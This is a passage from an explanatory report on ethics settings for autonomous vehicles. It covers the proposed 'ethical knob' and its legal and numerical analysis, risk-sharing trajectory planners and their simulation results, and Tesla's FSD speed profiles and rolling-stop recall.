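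But a passenger, unlike a programmer, uses the setting to protect their own life. Contissa and colleagues conclude that the defence of necessity may excuse a passenger who foresaw the danger and chose egoistic mode, as it would excuse a driver. The passenger might still have to compensate the victims, since the defence removes only criminal liability.

The dial would not work everywhere. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens in 1884, two shipwrecked sailors had killed a cabin boy for food, and the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. Where the law denies drivers this defence, passengers could not gain it by setting a dial.

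In later slides, also called *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor illustrate necessity with two climbers hanging from a fraying rope. If the upper climber does nothing, both will die, so the upper climber cuts the lower one loose. This is a much easier case than the car, because the lower climber was about to die anyway and even someone who counted both lives equally would cut the rope. By contrast, the pedestrian in front of an egoistic car would have lived if the car had swerved.

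### Deciding before there is any danger

A passenger who sets the knob at home is not in danger yet. When the danger comes, the passenger does nothing, because the car is already following the setting. Contissa and colleagues connect the two moments by pointing out that the passenger anticipated the danger. But a climber who packs a knife in case of an accident has also anticipated danger, and still sees how badly the rope has frayed before deciding whether to cut it. The passenger decides in advance, without knowing who will be in front of the car or how likely anyone is to die.

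Whether this matters depends on why the law accepts necessity as a defence. One reason is that we can't expect a terrified person to choose to die. This explains why a court might excuse a driver but not a programmer. A passenger who chose the setting calmly, perhaps weeks earlier, is more like the programmer.

Another possible reason is that saving the threatened life was permissible, regardless of how calm the person was. But then a programmer could argue that the software was acting permissibly on the passenger's behalf, as a bodyguard does. The passenger would have no legal advantage over the programmer, and the knob would be unnecessary.

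A better basis for the knob is the idea that people may give their own lives extra weight because those lives are theirs. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended a prerogative of this kind, which lets people count their own interests somewhat more heavily than other people's. People have this prerogative even when they are calm, and programmers can't use it to favor a stranger's life unless the stranger asks them to. Because the extra weight is limited, the prerogative supports a moderate k but not egoistic mode.

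None of these arguments covers passengers who never touch the dial. Their cars follow a default that somebody at the manufacturer chose, so the legal problem with programmers remains. Many people leave default settings alone, so this could apply to a large share of journeys.

### Turning the knob into a dial

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial with a continuous scale. Its position, *x*, is the weight of a passenger's life, and the weight of an outsider's life is 1 − *x*. Passenger priority is therefore

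k = *x* / (1 − *x*).

In the middle of the dial, at *x* = 0.5, *k* is 1. At *x* = 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so *k* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying and staying on course gives an outsider a 90% chance. With the dial at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car picks the option with the lower score, so it swerves. If the outsider's risk is 70% instead, staying scores 0.28, so the car stays on course. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

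With the dial at 0.95, k is 19. Contissa and colleagues consider a car that can either swerve, with a 10% risk to its passenger, or stay on course and certainly kill a pedestrian. The weighted expected harm is 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 for staying on course, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian.

The proposal's most extreme passenger values their own life 99 times as much as an outsider's, which puts the dial at 0.99. At that setting, the car kills an outsider for certain rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 2% risk of death. Swerving would have left a 98% chance that nobody died. Over a thousand such encounters, the setting would save about 20 passengers and kill 1,000 outsiders.

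The table shows how far a passenger would have to turn the dial for the car to stay on course in each case. It also includes the 10% and 50% example from the start of the report.

| Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Outsider's risk if it stays | Car stays if k is above | Car stays if the dial is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.83 |
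| 10% | 100% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 100% | 50 | 0.98 |

The scale could easily mislead people. Turning the dial from 0.5 to 0.6 raises k from 1 to 1.5, but the much smaller turn from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 19 to 99. A dial marked with k would show passengers more clearly what they were choosing.

When several people are at risk, the car multiplies each side's score by the number of people. Contissa and colleagues apply this to the first case, where the risk is 50% inside the car and 90% outside, but with four passengers and two people in front of the car. The scores become 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 for swerving and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 for staying, so the car stays. The dial makes no difference here, because an impartial car would also stay. The expected deaths are 2 from swerving and 1.8 from staying.

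Contissa and colleagues suggest that users might change the setting according to how many passengers they have. Under this formula, doing so would count the extra passengers twice.

A dial also doesn't settle how to combine the risks. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can stay on course, with a 90% risk of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% risk of killing each of three passers-by. Adding up the risks favours staying on course, with 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm, based on Rawls's work, that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. It would make the car swerve, because the person at greatest risk would then face a 60% chance of death instead of 90%.

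Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, since someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car stayed and a 45% chance if it swerved. They think Leben's approach is more plausible, though still debatable, in some cases where the injuries differ in severity, such as a choice between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one. A passenger who chose *x* = 0.5 would still depend on the programmer to choose between these two methods.

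### Where the dial should stop

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the most selfish settings would be legal, and they leave it to regulators and courts to set the limit. The simplest limit would be a cap on k. If the car estimates risks correctly, a cap of 3 means selfish settings kill, on average, at most three outsiders for each passenger they save.

A cap of 1 would follow from the equal worth of every life, since getting into a car doesn't make anyone's life more valuable. German and EU law already seem to set this limit. The dial would then run from 0 to 0.5, and passengers could use it to take on more than an equal share of the risk. An adult travelling alone might reasonably want that. But nobody should be able to impose that extra risk on a child or an unwilling companion, so the dial would have to stay at 0.5 unless everyone on board was an adult who had agreed.

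A cap slightly above 1 could reflect special duties to passengers. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and a taxi company owes its customers a safe ride. With a cap of 1.5, a car could favour a single passenger over one pedestrian but would still spare two pedestrians. The increase in deaths would be modest, at most half an extra death overall for each passenger saved. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest studying a similar compromise, in which the car protects its occupants if the numbers are similar and otherwise saves the most lives.

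The objection is that special duties to help someone don't usually permit us to harm somebody else. If two children are drowning, a parent may rescue their own child first, but may not push the other child off a raft to make room. The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised this problem for Scheffler's prerogative, which seems to let people harm others for their own benefit as well as decline to help them. A car that runs over a pedestrian to spare its passenger is doing harm, so special duties are a weak justification even for a small cap. They are a stronger justification when the danger comes from elsewhere, as when a lorry is about to hit either the car or a cyclist and the car can protect only one of them.

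A dial with no cap on the passenger's priority would need something like a right of self-defence to justify it. Many people think that someone under attack may kill any number of attackers if there is no other way to survive. But a pedestrian in the road isn't attacking the passenger, and the car is the main source of danger. Self-defence might justify harming a driver who deliberately tries to ram the car, but it doesn't justify a setting that applies to everyone outside.

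Necessity can't justify an unlimited k either, because it requires a proportionate response. Judging by the cases that Contissa and colleagues discuss, proportionality seems to depend on the size of the passenger's own danger as well as on k. They think a driver may let several pedestrians die to escape certain death. If there were 12 pedestrians, that would take a k above 12. Yet they doubt that a passenger may kill one pedestrian to avoid a 10% risk of death, which takes a k only just over 10.

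A regulator could reflect this by allowing a k above 1 only when the passenger is in grave danger, say a 25% chance of death or more. In everyday driving, such as overtaking a cyclist, k would stay at 1. This would rule out the last three cases in the table whatever the cap, and prevent passengers from imposing small extra risks on outsiders throughout every journey.

### Acting on the passenger's behalf

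The case for letting users choose draws heavily on the work of Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel dilemma with the child. As Contissa and colleagues explain, Millar argues that a device can be a moral proxy, meaning that it carries out a moral choice for somebody. An implanted heart device does this when it restarts the heart of a dying patient who may or may not want that. If the manufacturer sets the car to protect its passenger, the car acts as the manufacturer's proxy, even though the passenger is the one in danger. If the passenger feels obliged to die for the child, the car would override that conviction. Millar considers this paternalistic and wants designers to leave the choice to users where they reasonably can.

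This is a good argument for the altruistic half of the dial, since people are normally allowed to risk their own lives for others. It is much weaker for the selfish half, because the child's life is at risk too and the child has not chosen a proxy.

Takaguchi and colleagues add that a personal setting lets people take moral responsibility for how they use AI, and that people should be free to follow their own values "within limits". They think liberals would welcome the choice, and that utilitarians and contractarians could accept it if it saved the most lives by persuading more people to use AVs. The survey tested only indirectly whether it would do so. They concede that personal settings might be socially divisive or lead to stigma.

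The philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings "a terrible idea" in the title of a 2014 article. Lin has also argued that a programmer's choices are harder to forgive than a driver's panic, and a dial would put its user in the programmer's position. After a death, prosecutors could point to the setting and the date the user chose it.

The Conversation's *Self driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* suggests that manufacturers could shift liability to owners by letting them choose how the car responds in an accident. Contissa and colleagues largely agree, and expect that this would make it easier to bring AVs to market. Their one exception, which follows Lin, is that a manufacturer that offers an unlawful setting is liable along with the passenger who selects it.

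The exception gives manufacturers a reason to stop the dial at the legal limit, if they know where that is. If legislators leave the limit to the courts, a manufacturer may not learn that its dial exceeds it until someone has died. A cautious company might therefore offer no selfish settings.

### The price of a selfish setting

Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, or to offer less cover, because these settings put outsiders at greater risk. Less cover would be a bad solution, since injured outsiders might not get full compensation. A higher premium would be better, but the insurer would have to know the dial's position on every journey, because an owner could otherwise declare an impartial setting and switch to a selfish one before leaving home.

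The premium might also be too small to change many people's minds, like the $17 a year in expected damages in Johanna's country.

The later slides describe an early simulation of how people might respond to such costs. Contissa and colleagues based it on the public goods game, in which players secretly decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. With four players and a pot that doubles, each token a player contributes gives every player half a token, so the group gains but the contributor loses half a token. This is the same conflict as in the prisoner's dilemma objection to personal settings.

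In the simulation, 1,000 cars started with random knob positions and adjusted them over 1,000 rounds based on experience. Each position had a cost, which could stand for a premium, a fine or a guilty conscience. The cars quickly became egoistic when the cost was low, and became altruistic when it was fairly high.

These preliminary results support using a price to discourage selfishness, but they don't show how high it would have to be. The simulated crashes also involved a choice between one passenger and one pedestrian. If one of the two is certain to die, altruism changes who dies but not how many people die, so the collective benefit seems to come from the simulated game's rules rather than from the crash itself.

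### Cars that choose for themselves

Passengers may not want to think about how to set the dial. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) explores letting the car learn its own setting from simulated collisions. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tests many versions of a program, keeps the ones that score best and combines or alters them to produce the next generation. The programs here are neural networks, and the aim is a compromise between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values.

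Letting an algorithm choose the setting would spare passengers a difficult choice, but it would also weaken the legal argument for the knob, because passengers would no longer make that choice themselves. A programmer who is in no danger would have to decide how the algorithm scores a compromise between passengers and society, so the original legal problem would return.

Both the dial and the algorithm need good estimates of risk. In the case with the dial at 0.6, the car swerves only if the outsider's risk is above 75%. Hölzer argues that a car can't yet predict the results of swerving reliably enough for such decisions, because other road users may react unexpectedly and the car may lose grip if it leaves the road. Errors could also favour one side. If the software overestimated every risk to its passengers by a factor of two, a car with the dial at 0.5 would behave as if k were 2, and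 its passengers would wrongly believe they had chosen equality.

The dial may have little effect in an emergency under existing rules. Hölzer points to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that still need a driver ready to take over. It lets a car swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in its new path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Under these rules, a car couldn't swerve into a bystander to save its passenger. It probably couldn't swerve into a wall to save a pedestrian either, since that would be less safe for its occupants.

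### Choices that are easier to give passengers

Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, thinks the debate about crashes has given engineers few usable ideas for respecting people's autonomy, and looks instead at route planning. A passenger may want to avoid roads that collect personal data or a neighbourhood that feels unsafe, and being able to set such preferences gives them some control over an automated journey. But a fixed setting may not fit every situation. Someone who normally avoids a neighbourhood may want the car to drive through it on the way to hospital. A crash setting has the same weakness, with much worse consequences if the passenger forgets to change it.

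*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes an invented teaching case in which a robotaxi passenger selects "fastest route" and adds, "I'm late — please don't drive like a tourist". The passenger misses the train by three minutes and complains that the option was misleading. The engineers explain that the option changed the route but not the car's safety margins or the speed limits that follow from them.

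Separating the choice of route from how the car drives lets passengers choose where it goes without letting them reduce the space it leaves around a cyclist. This doesn't remove every conflict with people outside the car, because a faster route might pass a school. But a city can close a street to through traffic much more easily than it can check the setting in each car.

Some proposals would give owners more control over the driving itself. Vanian (2019) reports in *Why Self-Driving Cars Need 'Morality' Settings* that Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, recommended a "morality" setting at a conference in July 2019. It would let owners choose whether their cars sped and passed others or kept to the speed limit. Unlike a crash dial, which might never matter in a car's lifetime, this setting could affect the people around the car on every journey.

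## Two driving programs that divide risk between passengers and others

A crash dial matters only if cars face situations where somebody must be hurt and the software can still choose who. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls this trolley problem a myth because, in theory, an autonomous car should always be able to prevent a crash. The French website follows his claim with a sceptical "Really?"

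### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

A more careful version of the objection is that a dilemma requires a car that can't avoid a crash but has enough control to choose the victim, and these conditions seldom occur together. If the brakes and steering have failed, the software can't control whom the car hits. If they work and the car is moving slowly, there may be time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only bruise the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian could be fatal. At a speed where hitting the wall would kill the passenger, there is probably no time to steer.

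Twohig's claim still goes too far, since even Waymo's cars have had seven injury crashes with pedestrians. But an injury doesn't show that the software could have picked a different victim. Such choices may well be very rare, which weakens the case for a dial that works only in a crash.

The case for deciding how a car divides risk doesn't depend on trolley problems. Goodall proposed risk management instead, which covers the whole journey and not just its last second. The IEAI, an ethics institute in Munich, explains in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that even routine decisions about braking and distance implicitly determine who faces more risk. Two research teams have written driving programs that make this division of risk explicit, and have simulated what passengers and people outside the car gain or lose from it.

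### From many paths to one

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

1. It generates many paths for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different speeds.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to the car and to every other road user it has detected.
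3. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
4. It scores the paths in the best level that isn't empty and drives the one with the lowest score.

The planner repeats all this ten times a second.

To estimate risk, the planner uses a neural network that predicts how likely each road user is to be in each possible position. The chance of a collision is the total probability of the positions that the car's body would cover. The planner multiplies this chance by the estimated harm. Each road user's risk on a path is the highest value at any moment in the two seconds.

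Harm is the probability that the collision causes a serious injury or worse. The team used US crash records to fit separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed, which is why the earlier head-on crash was worse for the people in the lighter car.

The scale deliberately avoids ranking a death above a serious injury that someone survives. The planner also can't tell how many people are in another vehicle, so it counts each vehicle as one road user. Five people in an oncoming car would therefore count as one, while five pedestrians would count as five.

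### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner's "maximum acceptable risk" is a threshold that a path may exceed only if no available path stays below it.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. The planner normally weighs risk against comfort and progress, and accepts more risk the further the car falls below its target speed. In the simulation, the car overtook. With a risk threshold of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, and this didn't require a specific rule about scooters.

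If every path's risk is above the threshold, the planner ignores comfort and progress and scores the paths on risk alone. The threshold therefore mainly stops the car from endangering people for the sake of speed, and doesn't determine who should bear the remaining risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the threshold, based on how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. The threshold applies to each two-second path, so a car that stayed just below it all day could still put people at considerable risk over a year.

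### Four ideas of fairness in one score

The planner combines four ethical principles in its score for risk:

risk score = w₁ × (average risk) + w₂ × (inequality) + w₃ × (worst harm) − (w₁ ÷ n) × (responsibility)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each principle counts, and n is the number of risks in the calculation. For a given number of road users, minimising average risk is the same as minimising total risk. Inequality is the average difference between pairs of risks. Worst harm is the most severe harm that anybody could suffer on the path, however unlikely, scaled down to be comparable with the other terms. Responsibility reduces the weight given to people who helped create the danger.

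This is the formula in Geisslinger's dissertation. The 2022 preprint repeats the average risk in the last term, which would cancel the first term and remove total risk from the score. The text beside the preprint's formula makes clear that this is a misprint.

The preprint also lacks the division by n, and without it a person's risk can get a negative weight. Suppose there are three risks, and one belongs to a cyclist whom the planner holds half responsible. The cyclist's risk is divided by three in the average. If the subtracted term is also divided by three, the cyclist keeps half the normal weight. If the planner instead subtracts half of the whole risk, the cyclist's weight becomes negative, so this part of the score improves when the car puts the cyclist in more danger.

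The team combines several principles because each can lead to strange results by itself. The table adapts Geisslinger's three examples, each involving two people.

| Option A | Option B | Lower total risk | More equal | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | B | A | B |
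| Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | B | B | A |

In the second row, a planner based only on equality would injure both people as badly as possible rather than expose just one of them to a tiny risk.

Geisslinger set the weights using an online survey of nine questions like those in the table. Respondents judged as observers who did not know which person they might be. Averaged over 247 people's answers, the weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of respondents, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers. If someone answered at random, the chance of this would be about 7%.

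### What the score does to k

Minimising total risk means k = 1. Adding equality makes k depend on who is in more danger. Take one passenger with risk P and one outsider with risk O, and leave out the worst-off and responsibility terms. With the survey's weights,

score = 0.53 × (P + O)/2 + 0.12 × (the difference between P and O).

If the outsider is in more danger, this comes to 0.145P + 0.385O, so k is about 0.4. If the passenger is in more danger, the coefficients swap and k is about 2.7. Such a car would probably still satisfy the German rule against ranking outsiders below passengers, since it favours whoever is in more danger.

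The 2022 simulations gave equal weights to total risk and equality. In this simplified case, equal weighting makes the weight on the passenger's risk negative when the outsider is in more danger. The car could then improve its score by endangering its passenger more, even if this helped nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

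The responsibility term also changes k. If the planner assigns a pedestrian half the responsibility because they broke a traffic rule, their risk counts half as much, and k towards them is 2. Feess and Muehlheusser expected a high k to make pedestrians more careful. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the responsibility term will do the same, but they concede that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

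The term also works slightly in favour of people outside the vehicle. It assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however well they are driven, because their mass makes them dangerous.

### Two thousand dangerous scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing motion planners. Some scenes are recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The winning programs in a 2023 competition on such scenes solved only 36% to 50% of them, so the simulated cars crashed far more often than real cars do.

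The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. The selfish version put pedestrians and cyclists at significantly higher risk than the ethical one, while the car's own risk was similar under both.

In the dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the comparison using the survey's weights and tested each principle alone. The table shows total harm from simulated crashes, with every column in the same unit.

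| Program | The car itself | All other road users | Of these, unprotected people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

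Even the selfish car was much safer for outsiders than one that ignored risk, because avoiding a crash usually protects both sides. It achieved 92% of the reduction in harm to other people that the combined principles did, but only 69% for unprotected people. As the overtaking example suggested, hitting a cyclist endangers a car's passengers less than hitting a lorry, so a selfish car gives less weight to avoiding it.

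Switching from the selfish program to the combined one cut the harm to unprotected people by 56% and raised the harm to the car by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the AV, but harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23 (the third column minus the fourth). That increase of 1.07 is about twice the car's increase of 0.51. Total harm to people outside the car still fell.

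The differences may be partly due to chance, because they come from a limited number of crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the small amount of accident data as one reason harm and calculated risk did not match exactly in the 2022 tests.

The program that only minimised total risk did slightly better than the combined one, both for the car and for outsiders overall. Adding the other principles reduced harm to unprotected people by 0.08 units, but increased it by 0.16 for the car and 0.23 for people in other vehicles. On these figures, the more complicated score seems to achieve little.

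Geisslinger then added a maximum acceptable risk to the combined program. A threshold of one in 100,000 reduced total harm by 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00. The selfish and combined programs differed in total harm by only 2%. The threshold hardly changed how the harm was divided, so it can't replace a limit on k, but it may save more people than that limit would.

A stricter threshold of one in a million did worse, with a total of 12.73. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so slowing down or stopping could get it hit from behind. Real drivers would usually brake, so a strict threshold might work better with them, but it might also leave the car unable to move in busy traffic.

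The simulations also left out the responsibility principle. The other road users followed fixed paths, so it made no sense to hold them responsible for crashes they couldn't avoid. The results therefore don't show how much the principle would raise the danger to people who break the rules.

### Criticism of the Munich planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that Geisslinger's team took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

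The principles conflict with each other. In some simulated scenes, the paths that two principles favoured ended more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. This doesn't make the approach unworkable, because the weights exist to settle such conflicts.

The complaint about context is harder to answer. Rawls meant his principle of helping the worst-off to apply to a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives, not to two seconds of driving. A car that follows it puts avoiding a remote chance of a terrible injury ahead of avoiding a near-certain injury that is slightly less bad. The program that followed only this principle caused almost as much harm as the one that ignored risk.

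Somebody also has to choose the weights. Hölzer quotes a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair insist that "we the people" must decide whom cars save. Geisslinger's survey shows how a public choice could feed into the software, but 80% of its respondents were men, and most were German and young. The sample would have to be far more representative before anyone could call the result a public decision.

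Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner wrongly assumes an encounter looks equally risky from both sides. They say it ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt, but this criticism seems unfair because the planner's estimate of harm accounts for mass and protection. Their stronger point is that the two sides may not know equally well what the other is about to do.

### The view from the other vehicle

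Suppose an AV overtakes a slower car and pulls in ahead of it. The AV's sensors have tracked the other car throughout, so the manoeuvre looks safe. But the AV has just come out of the blind spot of the other driver, who has had no warning.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that makes two estimates for each encounter. The car's risk depends on how well it can predict the other vehicle, and the other vehicle's risk depends on how well its driver can predict the car. The planner can then use one of three scores:

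- The egoistic score counts only the car's risk, so k has no upper limit.
- The altruistic score counts only other road users' risk, so k is 0.
- The collective score is the average of the two, so k is 1.

The planner adds costs for leaving the intended route or missing the target speed, so the car can't keep everybody safe by standing still.

Of the 683 scenes, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of a US motorway. The team ran each scene once with the egoistic score and three times with each of the other scores, assuming in turn that other drivers found the car easy, moderately hard or very hard to predict.

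In one merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and joined behind them when they couldn't. Taking outsiders' risk into account therefore didn't always make the car more cautious. Across the three types of scene, the collective car covered between 1.2% less and 1.7% more distance on average than the egoistic car, so passengers would hardly have noticed a delay.

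Switching from egoistic to collective planning raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Total risk was the same or lower in every comparison.

### Why altruism did worst

The altruistic car had the highest total risk because it endangered itself so much, yet it did not consistently make other road users much safer than the collective car did. At the T-junctions where other drivers found it hardest to predict, it travelled 46 metres on average, compared with 52 for the egoistic car. Its average distance to the nearest vehicle was also shorter, at 3.6 metres compared with 4.1.

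The likely reason is that the altruistic score includes whether others can predict the car, but not whether the car can predict them. The possibility that an approaching driver might turn unexpectedly counts only towards the car's own risk, which has no weight in the score, even though a crash would hurt the other driver too.

A possible collision between two vehicles has only one probability, but the planner gives it two, one based on what each side knows. The figure for outsiders partly measures how threatened they would have reason to feel. Reducing it is worthwhile because a driver startled by an AV may swerve, but a 22.3% cut in this figure doesn't mean 22.3% fewer injuries.

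### From percentages to a rate of exchange

The 8% that passengers lose and the 8% to 22% that outsiders gain are shares of different amounts. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that passengers take on one unit of risk to spare others one or two.

Suppose the car's risk is 10 and one other road user's is 2. Raising the car's risk by 8% adds 0.8 and cutting the other's by 15% removes 0.3, so the total rises. If the car's risk is 2 and the other's is 10, the same percentages add 0.16 and remove 1.5, so it falls. The total also depends on the number of other road users, because the reported cut applies to each of them.

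Since total risk didn't rise in Tolksdorf and colleagues' comparisons, the risk to outsiders must have fallen by at least as much as the risk to the car rose. This justifies the trade at k = 1, but doesn't show whether a car with k = 2 would also make it.

Geisslinger's table allows a more direct calculation because all its figures are in the same unit. Compared with the selfish program, minimising total risk increased harm to the car by 0.35 units and reduced harm to everyone else by 0.99, a ratio of about 2.8. A designer choosing between only these two programs would therefore prefer the selfish one if k were above 2.8. The ratio for the combined principles was about 1.6.

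Lawmakers should not write either rate directly into law. The harm counted for the car includes collisions with walls and other fixed objects, which the other road users could not hit. Both teams also used the same neural network to predict traffic. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, and they switched to a simpler method when that happened. Geisslinger acknowledges that some of its predicted probability distributions extend beyond the road, which makes collisions with vehicles on the road look less likely than they are. In 2023, Geisslinger's university, TUM, planned to test the software in real traffic with its research vehicle EDGAR.

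### How much passengers would give up

The sacrifice looks small compared with the benefit of riding in an AV instead of a human-driven car. Suppose a selfish car exposed its passengers to 20% of the risk they would face with a human driver. Increasing that risk by 8.7%, the top of Tolksdorf and colleagues' range, would bring it to 21.7%.

In Geisslinger's figures, the car's average calculated risk was about 50% higher with the combined principles than with the selfish program (3.4 in 100,000 instead of 2.3), although its harm in crashes rose by only 6%. Even if passengers' real risk rose by half, it would go from 20% to 30% of their risk with a human driver. They would still be far safer, but a buyer who heard only that the risk was 50% higher might not think so.

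These results suggest that a designer could set a limit of k = 1 with little loss of safety for the car. The selfish program made the car about 4% safer than minimising total risk did, but more than doubled the harm to unprotected people. The gain doesn't justify that harm unless it persuades many people to give up more dangerous cars.

There is much less reason to push k far below 1. The program that optimised only for equality caused the car 5.42 more units of harm than the one that minimised total risk, and reduced harm to outsiders by only 0.08 overall. It cut harm to unprotected people from 1.58 to 0.89, so someone concerned mainly with cyclists might still consider it. But a separate weight for unprotected people would help them more directly than disregarding the car's passengers.

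Neither team tested values of k such as 1.5 or 3, so the simulations can't show whether harm to outsiders rises steadily with k or jumps at some point. A regulator considering a cap above 1 would want to know this first, for pedestrians and cyclists separately.

Checking that a car obeys the cap would also take many tests. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical programs usually chose such similar paths that the difference was hardly noticeable in a single scene and became clear only over thousands of scenes. Scenes in which different principles lead to paths many metres apart would make better tests, provided that manufacturers didn't know in advance which ones the regulator would use.

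## Tesla's speed profiles and the settings owners already choose

Some owners can already choose how their car drives around other people in everyday traffic, though not whom it saves in a crash. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on most roads. The owner picks one of five speed profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Profiles closer to "Mad Max" make the car drive faster and overtake and change lanes more often.

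A car using FSD is not an AV, because someone in the driving seat must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says that FSD's features don't make the car autonomous or replace the driver. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after Germany called the name misleading, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but kept the old name in the United States.

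### Saving time at other people's risk

A high k protects passengers, while a fast profile mostly saves them time and may make them slightly less safe, since speeding endangers them too. But the problem has the same structure, because the driver gets the benefit and outsiders share the risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fast profile saves a driver time worth $200 a year but adds crash risk that costs the people in the car $50 a year and people outside it $250. A selfish driver compares $200 with $50 and picks the fast profile, although its total cost is $300. If everyone does this and is equally exposed to other people's cars, each person gains $200 and bears $300 of extra risk, so they would all be $100 a year better off if nobody used it.

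Drivers' fear for their own safety limits how fast they want to go, but a purely self-protective setting would not. That limit is weakest in towns, where a crash that barely hurts the people in the car can kill a pedestrian.

### The rolling-stop recall

Before Tesla offered five driving profiles, its test version, FSD Beta, had three: "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". According to CarExpert, the Assertive profile followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often. It could also roll through a stop sign.

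Tesla described this feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). At an all-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop, the car could cross at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. It could do this only if the owner had enabled the feature in the profile settings, the car had a clear enough view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

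The recall report doesn't name the profiles. The Drive lists both Average and Assertive, while Motor Authority mentions only Assertive.

Those conditions depend on what the car has detected, so a rolling stop can be dangerous even though it may seem harmless and plenty of human drivers do the same. It saves the owner a couple of seconds but endangers people the car hasn't detected, such as a cyclist, because the software has less time to detect them than it would during a full stop.

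Tesla introduced the “rolling stop” feature in October 2020. It met NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as something the company did "proactively", although Tesla made the decision the day after its second meeting with NHTSA.

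The recall supports the idea that regulators can get software changed much faster than they can get heavy vehicles off the road. Tesla agreed to disable the feature ten days after the first meeting. But by then it had been on public roads for almost 15 months, and this was an easy case because the feature broke a clear traffic rule and was described to owners in the settings menu. A profile that passed cyclists 20 centimetres closer might not break any rule or appear in any menu.

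### Five profiles instead of a maximum speed

Owners could once set a maximum speed for FSD. Tesla replaced this control with the five profiles in version 14, released in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy*.

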